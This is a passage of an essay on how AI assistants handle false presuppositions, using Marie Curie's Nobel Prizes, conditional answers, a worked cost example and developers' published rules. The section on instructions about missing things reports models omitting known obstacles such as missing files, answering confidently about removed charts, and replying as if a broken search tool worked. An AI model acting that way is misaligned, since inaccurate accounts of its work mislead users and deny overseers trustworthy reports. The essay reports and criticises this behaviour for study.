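Two later experiments measured how much AI replies change what people believe, though neither was about presuppositions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's opposing view in 21.0% of cases, held their own view less strongly in 9.0%, and didn't change at all in 22.1%. In 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position, sometimes abandoning a view it had just supported. In the remaining cases, the AI agreed with them and they became more certain. An assistant therefore can't assume that "She won only two" will convince someone who is sure Curie won three.

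The assistants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) were more persuasive. Each argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the final trials, participants adopted that answer 79% of the time, and their confidence moved towards it by 33 percentage points on average. The assistants were no more persuasive when the assigned answer was right, and participants adopted false answers 82% of the time. Participants had answered only 49% of the initial questions correctly, so many probably had little firm knowledge with which to challenge a confident assistant.

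That makes mistaken corrections more worrying. Someone who has only heard about copper horse armour in *Minecraft* may well believe an assistant that denies it exists.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who really hold a false belief and letting them ask a question that depends on it. They could then randomly assign them different replies and check a week later what they believed. They would also need to include people whose beliefs were true and give some of them a mistaken correction.

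### Replies that combine answering and correcting

Question (a) asks when Curie won her third Nobel Prize. The reply "She won two, in 1903 and 1911" corrects the false presupposition and answers the nearest sound question, which is when she won her two prizes.

Finding the nearest sound question takes some judgement. Question (a) requires that the winner is Curie, that the prize is a Nobel, and that it is the winner's third. Dropping "third" leads to Curie's prizes in 1903 and 1911. Dropping "Curie" leads to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which won its third Nobel Prize in 1963. Both changes keep two of the three conditions, so they follow Godfrey's advice to keep as much of a failed query as possible equally well. Dropping "third" is the better choice because someone who names Curie almost certainly wants to hear about her.

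Sometimes the closest question without a false presupposition is not worth answering. For the woman on insulin who asked about a splinter, tips on treating a stubbed toe would only have distracted her from the advice to see a doctor.

An assistant that doesn't know whether the presupposition is true can give an answer and say when it applies. For example, a buyer might ask how long they have to return a car to a dealer. If the assistant doesn't know where or how they bought it, it could reply, "If you bought it online in the UK, you usually have 14 days after delivery to cancel." The buyer gets a usable answer and learns which facts it depends on.

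A conditional answer is honest only if the respondent is unsure about the condition. In classical logic, "If Curie won a third Nobel Prize, she won it in 1921" is true because she didn't win one, and it would be true with any other year. But a listener will think the speaker considers a third prize possible, so saying it would break Joshi's rule against saying things that lead the listener to a false conclusion.

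The respondent can also ask what the person meant, but this takes another turn, and it fails if the person has left or the reply goes to a program that can't answer. Asking makes most sense when the possible meanings would need long and very different replies. When the answers are short, giving all of them is quicker. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that when a question wrongly assumes there is only one of something, the system could list every answer without objecting to the assumption.

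Applied to the Curie questions, the three options look like this:

| Question | Correct, then answer | Answer on a condition | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | "She won two, in 1903 and 1911." | Misleading, if the respondent knows there was no third | "Do you mean her second?" |
| (b) Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize? | "No, she won two, in 1903 and 1911." | Not needed | Not needed |
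| (c) How many letters did Marie Curie write in 1903? | Nothing to correct | "40, if this archive has all of them." | "Do you mean all her letters, or those that survive?" |
| (d) When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize? | "She won two: physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911." | "1903 if you mean physics, 1911 if you mean chemistry." | "Which one?" |

The first column has the best replies to (a), (b) and (d). In (b), the "no" answers the question directly, and the rest adds information the person will probably want next.

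The conditional answer to (c) uses the invented figure of 40 letters from earlier, but it states the closed-world assumption, so the person can reject it. Still, nobody believes that one archive has every letter Curie wrote, so a better reply is "At least 40, but I don't know the total." This reply declines to give the total but shares what the respondent knows.

### A worked example with invented costs

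How sure should a respondent be before it corrects someone? Let *q* be the probability that the presupposition is true, and suppose that the respondent knows the right answer if it is. The costs below are invented for illustration:

| Reply | Cost if the presupposition is true | Cost if it is false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *q*) |
| Correct | 6 | 0 | 6*q* |
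| Answer on a condition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A conditional answer always has a loss of 1 and declining always has a loss of 3, so declining is never best. Answering directly has an expected loss of 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 1 when *q* is above 0.9. Correcting has an expected loss of 6*q*, which is less than 1 when *q* is below about 0.17. Between those values, the conditional answer is best.

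The presupposition about the user's sister at the airport has a probability well above 0.9 of being true, so the assistant should just help with the timing. For anyone who knows the list of laureates, the probability that Curie won a third prize is close to zero. The probability that the car buyer has a right to a refund is somewhere in the middle.

Declining is the best choice only when the respondent has no conditional answer to give. For example, a model with no information about copper horse armour can't say how many armour points it provides *if* it exists. Suppose the model thinks there is a 60% chance that the item is real. The expected loss is 3.6 for a correction and 3 for declining. It is more than 4 for a direct answer, since the model would have to guess the number. If a respondent knows what the answer would be but can't state a condition, declining is best when *q* is between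 0.5 and 0.7.

The best response, like the confidence threshold for declining, depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose answering on a false presupposition has a loss of *a*, correcting a true one has a loss of *r*, and giving a conditional answer has a loss of *c*. The respondent should then answer directly when the probability that the presupposition is true is above 1 − *c*/*a*, and correct it when that probability is below *c*/*r*. If the other losses stay the same, a conditional answer stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds 3, because declining then always has a smaller loss.

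A gentler correction does less damage if it turns out to be wrong. "I can find only two, in 1903 and 1911" is safer in this way than "She won only two." Kaplan's "I don't know of…" has the same advantage. If the gentler wording halves the damage from correcting a true presupposition, from 6 to 3, the respondent should correct whenever *q* is below a third.

The example also shows the problem with judging every question by the average. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 13% of questions to chatbots have a false presupposition. An assistant that knew nothing else would set *q* at 0.87 for every question, just below the threshold of 0.9, and would attach a condition to every answer. Users would soon tire of this. The problem comes partly from the made-up penalties, because conditions get more tiresome as they accumulate, and if the penalty for adding one were 1.5, the assistant would answer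 directly. But the assistant also needs evidence about the particular question, which the probes and checkers were supposed to supply.

### Instructions about things that are missing

"Fix the error in the attached file" presupposes that the person attached a file and that the file contains an error. "The" also suggests that there is only one error. Instructions don't have true or false answers, but a false presupposition affects them much as it affects questions, because nobody can follow this one exactly unless the file and the error exist.

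If there is no attachment, the assistant should say so and ask for it. The closed-world assumption is safe here because the assistant can see everything the person attached. It is much less safe for errors, because an assistant that finds none in a file may have missed one. In that case, it should describe what it checked and ask what went wrong when the person used the file. If it finds three errors, it can usually fix and list them all, much as a respondent to (d) can give both dates.

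Going along with a false presupposition can do more damage when an assistant is editing a file than when it is answering a question. An assistant that gives a date for Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, when she won only two, misleads one reader. If it is asked to fix a nonexistent error in a spreadsheet, it may change a formula that was working, and the person may not find out until the spreadsheet has gone to a client.

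OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports a problem of this kind. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

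*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary, which refers to "known obstacles". If the models knew about an obstacle, the fault lies in what they reported, and better detection wouldn't help. This is similar to the replies in which reasoning models noticed contrary evidence and left it out. Not mentioning a missing file is arguably worse, since someone who reads "Done" has no reason to look for a problem.

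When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. To reply correctly, a model only has to check whether there is an image, so a lack of knowledge about the subject can't explain o3's failures, as it could explain some failures on Curie's prizes. GPT-5's lower rate also shows that developers can greatly reduce the problem, at least in its simplest form.

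A request to look something up also presupposes a working search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Broken Search Tool" under avoiding deceptive interactions with users. That category seems right, because a model that can't search but replies as if it had misleads the user about where its facts came from, even if the facts are correct.

An agent that works for hours also has to decide whether to stop and ask. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user's answer before making consequential decisions.

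This is the company's description of its product, not a test result, but the policy is good. It also puts the conditional answer into practice. If a folder contains two files that the user could have meant, the agent can draft changes to the likelier one, leave the original unchanged, and explain which file it chose. If there is no such file, the agent has to ask.

### What developers' published rules ask for

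*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In a summary of one version, OpenAI tells its models to find out what a user is trying to achieve, "clarify assumptions and uncertain details", and offer criticism where warranted. It also warns against steering users with an agenda.

"Clarify" could mean correcting an assumption or asking about it, so this wording doesn't establish which reply to (a) is better. The February 2025 version of the Spec had a more specific rule in its section on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Under that rule, the facts in a reply to an objective question should not depend on the user's wording. Someone who asks (a) should therefore get the same facts about Curie's prizes as someone who asks (b).

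Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Claude should not deliberately create a false impression, whether through outright lies, technically true statements or selective framing. Kaplan's stonewalling system, which gave accurate zeros about a course that never ran, would have had trouble meeting that standard if it had known about the course. Claude may also answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. For example, it can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. The questions about Sherlock Holmes are similar.

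Both companies' rules are broad principles, and neither sets a threshold for how sure a model should be before it corrects someone. The rules also describe what the developers want their models to do, and actual behavior can differ. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2, for example, found models leaving out things that users needed to know.

### Assumptions that people dispute

The question "Why did the rise in the minimum wage destroy jobs?" presupposes that the rise destroyed jobs. Economists disagree about how often minimum wages eliminate jobs, and how many, so for a particular rise the assumption may be neither proven nor disproven. In that case, an assistant that called it false would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

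An assistant has good reason to at least point out that the assumption is disputed. Sieker and colleagues note that presuppositions are highly effective at embedding disputable as well as false information, because speakers present them as given. An assistant that explains how the rise destroyed jobs reinforces the assumption that it did. Somebody else may ask the same assistant why the rise didn't destroy jobs. If it accepts both assumptions, each person will get a confident explanation, and at least one of those explanations will rest on a false assumption.

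On the other hand, the person may already know that the claim is disputed. They may be preparing for a debate, or trying to understand an argument that they reject. An assistant that keeps telling them that not everyone agrees is tiresome and perhaps condescending. Political language is also full of contested assumptions. "Tax relief", for instance, implies that tax is an affliction. An assistant can't comment on all of them, and if it comments only on those it considers controversial, it may end up challenging one side more than the other.

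Attribution works much like a conditional answer and often satisfies both concerns. "Economists who find job losses usually say employers hire fewer people when labour costs more, but other studies find little or no loss" gives the explanation the person asked for and, with a few extra words, makes clear who accepts the assumption.

Attribution is even more useful for disputes about values. No study could establish the presupposition of "Why is inheritance tax unfair?", and assigning it a probability may not make sense, so the calculation with *q* doesn't apply. The assistant can reply that opponents call the tax unfair because it falls on money that somebody has already paid tax on. The word "opponents" is enough to show that others disagree. If the user has said that they are writing a speech against the tax, the assistant can leave out even this attribution.

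An assistant should still correct a plain falsehood when the subject is political. If a question assumes that Tino Chrupalla held a language course at the CDU conference, an assistant that knows he didn't should say so. The hard part is deciding which claims are disputed and which are simply false, because people who hold a false belief will usually insist that it is a matter of opinion. Under Anthropic's constitution, an assistant should give balanced information in neutral terms on contested questions and speak plainly where the evidence is clear, but someone still has to judge how clear the evidence is.

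A developer can check whether a model makes that judgement consistently by giving it pairs of loaded questions that lean in opposite political directions but whose assumptions are equally supported by the evidence. If the model objects to one side's assumptions much more often than to the other's, it is applying different standards.
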